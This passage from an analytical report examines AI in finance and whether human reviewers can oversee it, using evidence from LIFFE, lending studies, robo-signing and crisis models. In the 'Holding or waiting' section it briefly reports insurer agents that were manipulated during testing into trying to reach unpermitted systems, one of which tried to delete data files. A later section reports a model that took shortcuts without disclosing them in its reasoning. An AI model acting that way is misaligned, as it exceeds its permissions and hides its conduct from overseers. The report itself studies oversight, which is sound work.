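| Mid-1998 | 10% | The Independent |

In September 1997 LIFFE and DTB both waived their fees on the Bund. Early in 1998 LIFFE announced that it would build an electronic system by the end of 1999 to run alongside open outcry, which in effect committed it publicly to keeping the floor. DTB meanwhile offered LIFFE's members a computer and DTB's trading software. By the middle of 1998 LIFFE had decided to move its remaining Bund trading to screens, and after giving up member ownership in February 1999 it became an all-electronic exchange.

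LIFFE couldn't keep its trading floor, although the floor's defenders had a reasonable case almost to the end. In spring 1998 LIFFE still dominated trading in short-term interest rate contracts. A spokesperson credited open outcry for this, arguing that the Bund suited screens because it was a much simpler contract. Cantillon and Yin also cite research showing that trading tended to move to London when markets were volatile, so traders apparently valued the floor most at those times.

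Cantillon and Yin found, in preliminary estimates, that DTB won mainly by signing up firms that LIFFE's floor didn't reach. A LIFFE member needed staff in London, whereas a DTB member could in principle trade from anywhere, and regulators gradually allowed this. DTB's membership grew from 62 to 309 while LIFFE's stayed close to 150, and most of DTB's new members had never belonged to LIFFE. Lower costs also played some part. On a screen, one broker could talk to the client and enter the order, while the floor needed a second broker in the pit. DTB's transaction fee averaged 0.52 German marks per contract over the period, against 0.94 at LIFFE, although DTB demanded larger deposits on average and paid no interest on them.

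A bank that keeps its loan officers might face the same kind of threat from a lender that starts with customers the bank never wanted, such as a shopkeeper who needs £2,000 at midnight, and then grows.

Regulation also strongly affected the timing. DTB unsuccessfully lobbied the British authorities for access. Then a European directive opened the whole EU to it in January 1996, and a month later the American regulator gave US traders access. LIFFE had held about 70% of the market for years while those barriers stood, and lost nearly all of it within two and a half years of their removal. This is further evidence against the Systemic Risk Centre's view that the authorities can hardly slow this sort of change, although the barriers were never meant to protect human traders and kept many firms out of a useful market.

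The analogy has limits. DTB's machines replaced the people who handled orders, but traders still decided what to buy and sell. Futures trading also tends to concentrate on one exchange, while borrowers hardly care where other people borrow, so a bank that insists on human review could lose customers slowly for years without a collapse like LIFFE's.

### Why committees still vote on interest rates

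People still make some financial decisions, such as setting interest rates. Since 1997 the nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee have set the interest rate by majority vote. The American economist John Taylor had already published a formula in 1993 that calculates an interest rate from inflation and the state of the economy. Central bankers often consult such formulas, but no major central bank has used one to set rates automatically.

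The committee costs almost nothing compared with what depends on its decision, so replacing it would save very little. No rival can win the Bank's customers by setting the pound's interest rate more cheaply. The law gives the decision to the committee, whose members must explain themselves to Parliament. LIFFE was in the opposite position in all three respects. Its floor was expensive, it had a rival in Frankfurt and, from 1996, no legal barrier kept that rival out. Danielsson's argument predicts this difference, but since all of these conditions differ at once, it is impossible to tell from the comparison which of them matters most.

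Even when committee members cast every vote, AI can influence their decisions by supplying more and more of the information they rely on. Fernández and colleagues describe Project Spectrum, in which the Bank for International Settlements, the European Central Bank and Germany's Bundesbank use generative AI to sort product data and estimate inflation in real time.

### Caution in the second line

Inside firms, the clearest evidence of restraint comes from the second line, the risk and compliance functions that oversee the business. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables, one with UK-focused and challenger banks, one with the largest global banks and one with insurers. According to its summary, the second line still approached AI with caution, which "may delay AI deployment pipelines". The participants, whom the Bank doesn't name, disagreed about whether this much caution was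 optimal or inevitable. The Bank had invited them to discuss what was holding adoption back, so complaints about caution were to be expected. Still, the summary shows that the second line in these firms can slow AI down even when the business wants it.

How long the delay lasts depends on its cause, and roundtable participants described several. One is a shortage of people who understand the technology, which firms can address by hiring or training more. Another is that validation methods no longer suit the models. Validators traditionally study how a model turns inputs into outputs, and participants said this would not be sustainable as generative and agentic systems multiplied. This delay shortens as soon as a firm adopts a quicker method, whether or not that method is as good. Contract negotiations with AI suppliers also cause delay, which some participants expected the market to resolve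 eventually.

One cause of this restraint should last longer, because second-line staff will want to be able to show that the firm meets its supervisors' expectations for as long as supervisors check. The firms also supported the existing framework, and several praised the Bank's guidance on model risk management (the routines by which a bank validates, approves and monitors its models) as pragmatic. Their support is some evidence against the view that competition wears down every restraint, since these competitors are content with a rule that binds them all.

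### Supervisors lag behind the firms they supervise

Supervisors have adopted generative AI much more slowly than firms. Fernández and colleagues report that 30% of financial institutions say they have fully deployed it, and another 43% use it in particular teams or workflows. Among supervisors, 2% report sustained deployment, 16% limited deployment and 16% pilot projects, while 36% say generative AI does not yet apply to their work. The categories don't match exactly, and firms may be quicker to call something "fully deployed", but differences in wording could hardly explain a gap this large.

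Supervisors who use AI mostly use it to assist their staff. Their early agents review documents or guide inspectors, and human examiners make the final judgement. This is partly deliberate, because supervisors avoid models whose output they couldn't defend in court. But much of it is because they lack good data, work with old computer systems and rigid purchasing rules, and struggle to find skilled staff. Their limited use of AI therefore doesn't show that they would avoid relying on it if these constraints were removed.

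The delay still fits Danielsson's recent view that supervisors feel no equivalent of the pressure on firms, with at least one exception. Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services* reports that the Bank of England already has 2,000 AI agents for its 5,800 employees and expects to have 5,000. A lack of competitors therefore does not guarantee that an authority will hold back.

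Supervisors' slowness also weakens their oversight of banks. In a 2025 study of 148 supervisors, 54% said they lacked the capability to assess or oversee AI tools and models. A bank's promise to keep people in charge is less credible if supervisors can't check it.

### Holding or waiting

Much of the present restraint looks temporary. Agents still fail seriously in testing. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the FSB's final report in which a large life insurer found during testing that its agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. An insurer has good reason to hold back after such a test, but that reason disappears if the next version passes.

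Many in the industry expect the limits on AI's autonomy to loosen. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports on research by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft in which banks foresee AI making important credit, treasury and risk decisions autonomously. SAS and Microsoft sell such systems, so the finding should be treated with some caution. The FCA has less commercial interest, and its report *The Mills Review* also describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

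Governments also press firms to adopt AI. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) calls scaling AI "a strategic imperative" for growth and competitiveness. Danielsson pictured authorities reluctantly going along with what banks do, whereas the British government is urging banks on. The plan also calls for safe and responsible adoption, but a risk officer who wants another six months of testing now has to argue against national policy as well as the sales department.

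So limits that rest on immature technology or scarce staff are probably temporary, while those backed by law, or protected by the absence of a rival, have a fair chance of lasting. The Bank of England surveys firms every two years, and the 2028 edition should be a better test than anything available now. If agents are reliable and validation queues are shorter by then, but the share of firms that let agents make payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes is still below 10%, Danielsson's argument will look weak for those tasks. His supporters could still point out that LIFFE's share of trading in Bund futures barely moved for five years before it collapsed.

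## Do people who review AI decisions catch the errors?

Reviewers catch some of an AI's errors, but they also overrule correct decisions, and in some settings they do more harm than good. They tend to do best when they have information about the case that the AI lacks.

Long before banks used AI, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why people struggle to check a computer's decisions. It examined industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator watched, ready to take over. Engineers had automated whatever they could and left the operator with the rest, including checking the computer. Bainbridge called checking it "an impossible task", because the engineers had installed the computer to do the job better than the operator. The computer also considered more factors, and did so faster, so nobody could check its decisions in real time. The operator could only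 judge whether the results looked acceptable.

### Why a reliable system is hard to check

Attention fades when nothing happens. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. A loan officer who reads 40 files a day will see about two errors a week if the AI gets 1% of its decisions wrong. If a better model gets 0.2% wrong, the officer will see one error every two and a half weeks, with about 500 correct files in between.

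Requiring the officer to write something for every file may not help much. Industrial plants similarly required operators to fill in a log, but Bainbridge observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

An officer who is paying attention can still make mistakes through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence, which may be in the same file, shows it is wrong. People may do this because they put less effort into looking for other information once they have a machine's answer, an explanation that *Black Box Warning* (2023) takes from earlier research on automated aids. The same article describes a study of computer-read heart traces, in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases.

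Even an alert and sceptical officer needs something to check the AI against. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that catching errors depends on how detectable they are as well as on the reviewer's ability. The error over the bakery's repair bill is detectable because the bill is in the accounts and the officer can ring the owner. If the model gives slightly too much weight to one of several thousand variables, an officer reading files one at a time has almost no chance of noticing.

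### When loan officers have the final say

In ordinary times, software can make better loan decisions than people. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment at one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States. Loans underwritten by the algorithm made 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than loans underwritten by people. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complicated loans, people did much worse, while the algorithm's results hardly changed.

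That experiment compared people with a machine, but a bank that keeps a human in the loop needs to know what people add to the machine. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines this question at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company's AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. One of 24 loan officers then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The company assigns applications at random, so officers can't choose the easier ones.

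The officers often overrode the AI, which had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved. On average, they also lent more than the AI advised, for longer, and at 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each of 18,490 loans from 2024 with an estimate of what it would have earned on the AI's terms. The officers' changes raised profit slightly on average, but made about 43% of the loans less profitable.

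That average depends heavily on what interest the AI would have charged borrowers it wanted to refuse, which nobody could observe. If every borrower had paid the rate the AI recommended, the officers' average contribution would have been a loss of about 0.5% of the amount lent. The sample also contains only loans the officers approved, so it doesn't show whether they were right about the applicants they turned away.

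Officers did better when they had learned something in the meeting. If an officer noted that the borrower's family would help to repay, the officer's changes earned about 460 yuan more per 100,000 yuan lent than on other loans. The figure was similar when the officer had found an explanation for a lawsuit or an unusual movement of cash. The changes earned roughly 600 to 1,000 yuan less when the officer came from the borrower's hometown, or had approved fewer loans than colleagues and needed to catch up. Officers also did worse at the busiest hours and around national holidays.

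In July 2024 the company began to judge officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, personal ties and pressure to catch up did less damage, and what officers learned in meetings became more useful. But the effects of tiredness and distrust of the AI got worse, so better incentives fixed only some of the problems.

This company's history fits poorly with Danielsson's argument, because competition helped bring people back into its lending decisions. From 2021 to the middle of 2023, its AI made every lending decision alone. Then regulators capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk. Tougher competition also pushed it to lend to a wider range of small businesses, where information that is hard to put in a database presumably matters more. The company then brought back loan officers.

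### How reviewers can add errors

The earlier calculation of what a review is worth to the bakery's bank included the errors an officer catches but not the correct decisions the officer overturns.

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 loan decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. Reviewers catch 60 of the 100 errors and miss 40. They also override 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions, which creates 198 new errors. The bank ends up with 238 wrong decisions, up from 100 before the review.

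Review reduces the number of errors only if

error rate × detection rate > (1 − error rate) × wrongful override rate.

In this example, the reviewers break even if they override about 0.6% of the AI's correct decisions, or one in 165. That standard is hard to meet when they have to judge whether a small business will still be solvent in three years.

The same reviewers can be useful with a poor model and harmful with a good one:

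| Wrong decisions by the AI, out of 10,000 | Errors that reviewers catch | Correct decisions that reviewers spoil | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 190 | 390 |
| 100 | 60 | 198 | 238 |
| 20 | 12 | 200 | 208 |

A bank that installs a better model but keeps the same review process may make more errors than if it had dropped the review.

Some errors are worse than others, so counting them isn't enough to judge the review. In the middle row, reviewers spoil 3.3 correct decisions for every error they catch, so the review is still worthwhile if the errors they catch are, on average, more than 3.3 times as harmful as the ones they make. This could easily be true for the bank, which loses far more when a £40,000 loan goes bad than the £500 profit it gives up by refusing a sound bakery. It is less likely to be true for the bakery, and a reviewer who knows which mistake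 is worse for the bank will lean toward refusal.

Reviewers can also look at fewer files. If the bank can identify the tenth of its decisions that contains three-quarters of the errors, reviewers see 1,000 files, 75 of them wrong. At the same rates, they catch 45 errors and wrongly overturn 18 or 19 correct decisions, so the bank's total errors fall from 100 to about 74. The real gain would be smaller, because the hard files will probably produce more wrongful overrides than the easy ones.

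Reviewers may also prefer checking selected cases to checking every one. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists, in four groups of three, 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of student tests. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer where they had noticed that the AI was weak. These were small workshops, so their results are more useful for suggesting ideas than for showing what works.

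### What people know that the model doesn't

Several field studies have found reviewers who did improve on a credit model, and most of them had information that the model lacked.

For *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with a company that sells credit scores to firms that supply goods on credit. They randomly gave half of 428 such lenders a slider to move the recommended credit limit up or down based on their private knowledge of the customer. Later payments and credit scores improved more among customers of the lenders with the slider. But the slider made a detectable difference to credit risk only for very obscure customers, private firms with neither public accounts nor a social media presence.

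When several lenders competed for the same customer, those with the slider won more sales but also took on worse credit risks. That may have been a sensible trade-off or just a salesperson's optimism, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. The model dates from 2019 and could already use social media data. Today's AI can use far more information, so there are probably fewer customers about whom a person knows something the AI doesn't.

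Local knowledge also seems to help in mortgage lending. UCLA Anderson Review reports that local loan officers rejected 11.5% of refinancing applications, while remote officers rejected 16.5%, and that locally processed loans defaulted no more often. The comparison didn't involve AI, but remote officers are limited in a similar way to AI models, since both rely mainly on the file.

People may sometimes spot risks that an algorithm misses, even when both have the same file. LendingClub, an American online lender, picked some borrowers at random for human verification. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) compared them with borrowers who had identical credit profiles but were not reviewed. The reviewers charged higher interest, and the size of the increase helped predict who would default, beyond the algorithm's own prediction. Woo and colleagues think some of the increase was just caution,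 which would raise rates for good borrowers too. The study doesn't establish that the reviews left the lender or its customers better off.

The most important favourable evidence for finance comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Khoei (2025, *When Models Fail*) studied 179,968 car loans from the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen. At both companies, software was much more likely to decide the application once a borrower's credit score passed certain thresholds, so Khoei could compare similar borrowers just above and just below them. Before the pandemic, automated and human decisions performed about equally. Among loans made after the pandemic began, the automated ones were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely within three years.

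The size of this effect is hard to take literally, because only 2.7% of the loans in the sample defaulted within three years. Crossing a threshold changed the method for fewer than one borrower in ten, so the calculation scales up a much smaller difference in defaults, along with any error in it. The direction of the effect is more believable, because Khoei also found that lenders that had automated everything fared worse during the pandemic than lenders that used both methods.

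The human underwriters had become more careful, lending smaller amounts for shorter periods. Khoei suggests that they also gave less weight to credit scores that payment holidays had inflated, and anticipated layoffs in the industries that the pandemic hit hardest. A model trained on data from earlier years could not have accounted for either. This is an example of wrong-way risk, and it is a stronger argument for keeping people involved than any finding in the studies from stable years.

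These underwriters made their own decisions and could not fully see how the software had assessed the application, so their example is not quite an argument for having people review AI decisions. An officer who starts from the AI's recommendation might have accepted it in April 2020.

### Measuring detection in medicine

Researchers can't easily measure how often reviewers catch AI errors in lending, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The measurements are better in medicine, where researchers can often compare a reviewer's answer with what a surgeon later found.

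In one experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals examined the same 200 cases for a torn knee ligament twice, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, in random order and two weeks apart. With the AI, they made 290 errors in 8,000 readings. In 132 of these errors (45.5%), the clinician was right without the AI but followed its wrong diagnosis when it was provided. This pattern, called automation bias, affected specialists as well as less experienced doctors. In interviews afterwards, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

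The AI corrected 833 readings and spoiled 132, so the 45.5% figure does not mean that it did more harm than good. The clinicians alone were wrong in about 13% of readings and the AI alone in about 9%, but together they were wrong in less than 4%. The clinicians still reached the right diagnosis about two-thirds of the time when the AI was wrong, and they reached a wrong one in only about 0.7% of readings when it was right.

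These reviewers performed impressively, but they knew how reliable the AI was at each level of confidence and had seen examples of its mistakes before they began. If they reviewed 10,000 decisions by an AI that was wrong only 1% of the time, at the same rates they would catch about 67 errors and introduce about 65 new ones. Reviewing would then have almost no net benefit, even if they stayed just as attentive.

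Other reviewers have done far worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The exact figures don't apply to lending, because the suggestions were staged and the 30% error rate is much higher than any bank would accept. But banks introduce AI in a similar way, starting with a run of easy successes.

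Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. The combination usually helped when people alone were better than the AI, and usually hurt when the AI alone was better. This is consistent with wrongful overrides, since a more accurate AI gives reviewers more correct decisions to overturn. It also suggests that studies of older systems may overstate how much reviewers help today, because AI has since become better than people at many more tasks.

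There is less evidence about the generative AI that now drafts credit memos and risk reports. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that fluent, confident prose may worsen automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

### Do the AI's explanations help?

A reviewer who knows why the AI refused a loan knows where to look for a mistake. If the software lists rising costs as its main reason for refusing a bakery's loan, the officer can check the costs and find that a single repair bill caused the increase.

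In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the information systems researcher Tian Lu describes testing this idea with working loan evaluators. Only some of them could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. Those who could did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they were right more often when they did. They did best when the factors seemed to contradict one another, which was a sign that the algorithm had misjudged the case. Overall, people working with the algorithm rejected fewer good borrowers without a significant increase in risky approvals, but evaluators who disagreed with it too often made decisions worse.

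Explanations are less useful when they merely look convincing. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), people reading X-rays saw the AI's verdict and a heatmap marking the parts of the image it was based on. Their accuracy rose by 13.4% when the AI was right and fell by 4.8% when it was wrong (9.6% among students). The heatmap did not protect them from a wrong verdict, perhaps because a coloured patch on an X-ray looks like evidence even when nothing is there. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about heatmaps, and recommends recording the clinician's decision both before and after they see the AI's result.

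The explanation seems to have helped Lu's evaluators because it gave them something to test against the rest of the file. That is harder when the explanation is a paragraph the AI wrote about itself. Daníelsson warns that asking an AI after the fact why it did something yields partial and often misleading answers. The reasoning a model writes down as it works may be incomplete too. In October 2026 Google described a training run after which a model more often took shortcuts without mentioning them. A reviewer who relied on that model's written reasoning would have missed those shortcuts, however carefully they read it.

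### Losing the ability to check

Reviewers also need to be able to do the job themselves, and people get worse at jobs they no longer do. Bainbridge noticed that the operators of the first automated plants had previously run them by hand. They relied on skills that later operators would never have the chance to learn, because those skills come from making decisions and seeing the results, and classroom teaching was a poor substitute.

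Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs that using AI weakens experienced doctors' own skills. They studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had begun to use AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload might explain part of the drop. But it measured how well people perform without AI, as bank staff must when a model fails.

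No study has measured a comparable decline among loan officers or risk managers. Any decline might be slower in finance, where skill depends less on spotting things by eye and more on knowing how businesses fail. It might also go unnoticed for longer, because a bad lending decision can take years to show up, while a doctor's miss can come to light at the next examination.

Practice is the obvious remedy. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in every shift, and a bank could have officers decide some applications before they see the AI's answer. This costs money. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, even though training appears least necessary there because people rarely have to step in.

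If a bank automates its junior jobs, new staff never acquire the skills that practice is meant to preserve. Daníelsson expects oversight to weaken slowly in this way as junior risk and operations roles disappear. In lending, the damage might not show until experienced staff retire.

Two of the lending studies suggest how hard it would be to return decisions to people. During the pandemic, car lenders that used both automated and human underwriting sent only modestly more applications to human underwriters, because their existing staff were busy and hiring and training others took too long. The Chinese company that Chen and colleagues studied had more time. When it brought people back in 2023, it was able to recruit experienced loan officers from other financial institutions because those institutions had kept training them.

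## What happens when AI works faster than people can check?

Most of the reviewers in those studies had time to think. The Chinese loan officers, for example, spent about half an hour with each applicant. AI can take that time away by producing more decisions than people can read, or by acting before they have finished reading. Hiring more reviewers can fix the first problem, if the bank is willing to pay them, but not the second.

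### Fifty reviewers and 50,000 decisions

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. The paper is about AI companies that automate their own research, but the idea applies just as well to a bank. The paper also distinguishes the oversight an organisation achieves from the oversight it is capable of, because an organisation may do less than it could, either to save money or through neglect.

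Suppose a bank's AI makes 50,000 decisions a day about card limits, payments and small loans, and a proper review takes six minutes. Reviewing every decision would take 5,000 hours a day, or about 714 people working seven hours each. If the bank employs 50 reviewers, they can spend about 25 seconds on each case, or review 3,500 cases (7%) properly and leave the rest unchecked.

If the AI gets 1% of its decisions wrong, it makes 500 errors a day. Assume again that a proper review catches 60% of the errors it covers. The full staff of 714 would catch 300. Fifty reviewers who read 3,500 randomly chosen cases would catch about 21 of the 35 errors in them. Skimming every case would catch more if a 25-second glance catches more than 4.2% of errors, which it may well do. But tired reviewers who skim everything may also overturn some of the 49,500 correct decisions by mistake. Skimming also produces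 a record of human approval for every case, whereas a bank that reviews 7% properly has to admit that nobody read the rest. A manager who worries about how the oversight looks will therefore prefer skimming, even where it catches fewer errors.

At the earlier price of £4 a review, full review would cost £200,000 a day, while the fifty reviewers cost £14,000. This bank could close much of the gap by spending more but chooses not to.

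Better AI doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. Chan and colleagues list effects in both directions. More accurate systems need less checking, AI can leave logs that are easier to audit than a person's work, and automating routine tasks frees staff to review. But AI also produces more work to review, and the firm may cut the staff it has freed. If the bank's next model has half the error rate and makes twice as many decisions, it will still make 500 errors a day, and the fifty reviewers will have under 13 seconds for each case.

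In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI-produced work could overwhelm human reviewers long before AI produces anything too difficult for experts to understand. They found that reviewers in leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer comments per line of code as the amount of code grew.

### Signing without reading

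American banks once reduced a human check to just a signature, without AI. After the housing crash, they had to process many foreclosures, in which a lender takes a home because the borrower has stopped paying. In 23 states and jurisdictions, a foreclosure had to go through a court. A bank employee typically swore in an affidavit that the bank held the mortgage and that the borrower was behind on payments. Judges routinely decided these cases from the paperwork, so they relied on the employee to have checked the facts.

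Jeffrey Stephan signed such documents for the lender GMAC Mortgage after three days of training for the job. In the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he testified that he received about 400 a day, which leaves roughly a minute for each. He compared the main figures with the company's computer system and checked the borrower's name and his own authority to sign. He didn't read every paragraph, inspect the attached exhibits, or sign in front of the notary.

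Wells Fargo's signers were faster still, and some admitted to signing up to 600 documents a day, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012). HUD, the US housing department, insured these loans. Most signers checked only that their own name was correct. The bank had given them the title "vice president of loan documentation" so that they could sign, and one had previously worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller.

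The signers told senior management that they couldn't handle the workload. In March 2008 management responded by cutting the time allowed from 5–7 days to 24–48 hours. An email encouraged staff to set aside 30 minutes each day for signing. They often had more than 100 affidavits to sign by noon, so half an hour would have given them less than 18 seconds per affidavit.

One middle manager planned a two-week trial in which she and her staff would read and verify the affidavits before signing them, to prove how many people the job required. Within a few days the backlog was so large that senior management noticed, and she had to stop the trial and go back to signing unread documents.

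Other banks had similar arrangements. Bank of America expected staff to process as many as 50 documents an hour in its performance reviews, according to National Mortgage News' *HUD Audits Detail 'Robo' Behavior on FHA Loans*. A Chase employee conceded in testimony included in ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* that she had no personal knowledge of what she signed, but claimed "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". The practice became known as robo-signing.

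In late 2010 the Federal Reserve and three other agencies examined 14 mortgage servicers, the firms that collect payments and handle foreclosures, and read about 2,800 files on borrowers who were seriously behind on their payments. Only a small number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had filed for bankruptcy or was keeping to a modified payment plan. The agencies warned that their sample was too small to give a reliable error rate, but it suggests that most of the unread affidavits supported foreclosures that a careful reader would also have approved. Because errors were apparently rare and homeowners suffered most of the loss from them, a review was worth very little to the bank by the earlier formula, which would help explain why the practice lasted.

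The agencies also found that the servicers had put speed and low cost above accuracy, and that all 14 had weak quality control and internal audit. An outsider exposed Stephan's signing. ABA Journal's *How 2 Pro Bono Lawyers Uncovered Robo-Signer* describes how Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer defending a Maine homeowner without pay, grew suspicious after finding Stephan's name on several documents.

Robo-signing suggests that a legal requirement is not enough to keep humans involved. The law already required a person to vouch for the facts, and the banks complied only in the narrow sense that a person signed. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012) found that the five largest servicers of FHA-insured loans had used flawed processes for 34,357 claims worth more than $4.1 billion. Those firms agreed to a $25 billion settlement in 2012.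 Its terms largely restated what an affidavit had always meant, by requiring signers to review reliable evidence of the default themselves.

### A software company doubles its output

Programmers have since run into the same problem with AI. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double output per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked the pull requests of 802 of the company's developers. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that a colleague normally reviews. By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44 a month, up from 21. Developers' own use of AI explains an increase to about one and a half times the earlier number, but the study can't establish how much of the remaining increase AI caused.

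The company's total number of changes roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half.

| Share of all proposed changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and there were more reviewers than before. But the number of changes each reviewer approved without comment roughly doubled. The total volume of changes tripled, and the share that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed changes grew about ninefold.

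Despite this, the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is how He and colleagues interpret it. It also gives some support to the suspicion that much human review was a formality.

The study is weaker evidence that the company can do without human reviewers. AI review expanded at the same time and may have caught problems that people would have caught. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, so a change with an undiscovered security hole counts as a success. He and colleagues note that reverts also miss defects, incidents and code that is becoming harder to maintain. They looked for extra bug fixes in the two weeks after AI-written changes and found none, but they call that check coarse. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit from AI, because it had no limit on its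 use of AI tools and a lot of new code, where AI helped most.

A bank should be careful about applying the result to lending. Developers can often undo a bad change as soon as they find it, but a bank may take three years to discover a bad loan, and by then the borrower has spent the money. If the bank measured quality by how often decisions were reversed, a lending system could get worse for most of those three years while the measure stayed flat.

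### Run or stay

More money would solve the problem in the cases described so far. The bank with 50,000 decisions could hire the 714 reviewers it needs, and Wells Fargo could have hired enough people to do the reading. But in a fast-moving market, a bank may not have time for a review, however many people it employs.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model a crisis as a choice that many investors face at once. Each can *run*, by selling assets or withdrawing funding, or *stay*. A crisis happens if the share who run is larger than the financial system can withstand. Running pays nothing. Staying costs something, such as the interest on a position, but earns more than that if there is no crisis. With a cost of 2 and a gain of 5, the payoffs are:

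| | Crisis | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | −2 | +3 |

Investors don't know how many others will run. In the model, an investor on the borderline between staying and running treats every share of runners, from none to all, as equally likely. If the system can withstand 40% of investors leaving, this investor sees a 40% chance of no crisis. Staying gains 3 if there is no crisis and loses 2 if there is one, so its expected value is 40% × 3 − 60% × 2 = 0, the same as running. The threshold is the cost of 2 divided by the difference of 5 between the two outcomes, or 2/5.

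If the system is weaker than that and investors have accurate information, they all run. A system that could have survived losing 35% of its investors then collapses because all of them leave.

AI enters the model through speed. Human investors who try to run may be too slow, and then they are in the same position as if they had stayed. AI investors always get out. If a human succeeds with probability *p*, and a share *μ* of investors are AI, the threshold becomes

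(cost ÷ gain) × [(1 − *μ*) × *p* + *μ*].

Suppose humans get out half the time. The threshold is then 20% with no AI investors, 30% when half the investors are AI, and 40% when all of them are. A system that can withstand losing a quarter of its investors is safe when they are all human but suffers a run when half are AI. Humans also have more reason to run, because they expect the AI investors to leave first.

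This result depends on how easily investors can leave, so any technology that made selling easier would have the same effect, even if it weren't intelligent. In the model, better information from AI also makes investors' behaviour more all-or-nothing, with fewer needless exits from a sound system and more complete runs on a weak one. Shared data and similar AI models make it easier for investors to move together, and this danger grows in a monoculture, where many institutions rely on the same few systems.

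Danielsson and Uthemann leave time and falling prices out of their equations but describe both in words. The first to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt, so each seller wants to go first. AI could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. Danielsson gives the example of Archegos, an investment firm whose collapse in 2021 left several banks with large positions to sell. The quickest sellers, Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, escaped with small losses. The slowest were Credit Suisse, which lost $5.5 billion, and Nomura, which lost $2.87 billion.

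Suppose a treasurer has to approve a £2 billion bond sale recommended by an AI while other banks are selling and the price is falling by 0.1% a minute. A six-minute review would cost the bank £12 million, compared with £4 for reviewing a loan file. If the AI was right, the bank has lost that £12 million for nothing. After one such loss, the board may well let the AI sell without approval.

AI can also calm a market. When AI systems assess a shock as manageable, they hold or buy, and the shock fades quickly. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to smooth out small shocks and amplify large ones, but this prediction is still largely theoretical. Danielsson says that treasury departments are already among the largest users of AI within banks. However, fewer than one in ten of the British firms surveyed in 2026 let AI agents execute trades or make payments, or planned to within a year, so most treasurers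 presumably still approve sales themselves.

### Trust earned on calm days

Wrong-way risk normally means that a firm's exposure to a danger grows as the danger grows. A lender has it if its borrowers draw on their credit lines just before they fail. Danielsson and Uthemann apply the term to AI because they expect AI to be least reliable when the most depends on it.

Part of the reason is the shortage of crisis data described earlier. The existing data also can't show how governments and central banks will respond, partly because officials deliberately keep their intentions vague and partly because the people in charge change. Officials may not know what they will do until they see the circumstances.

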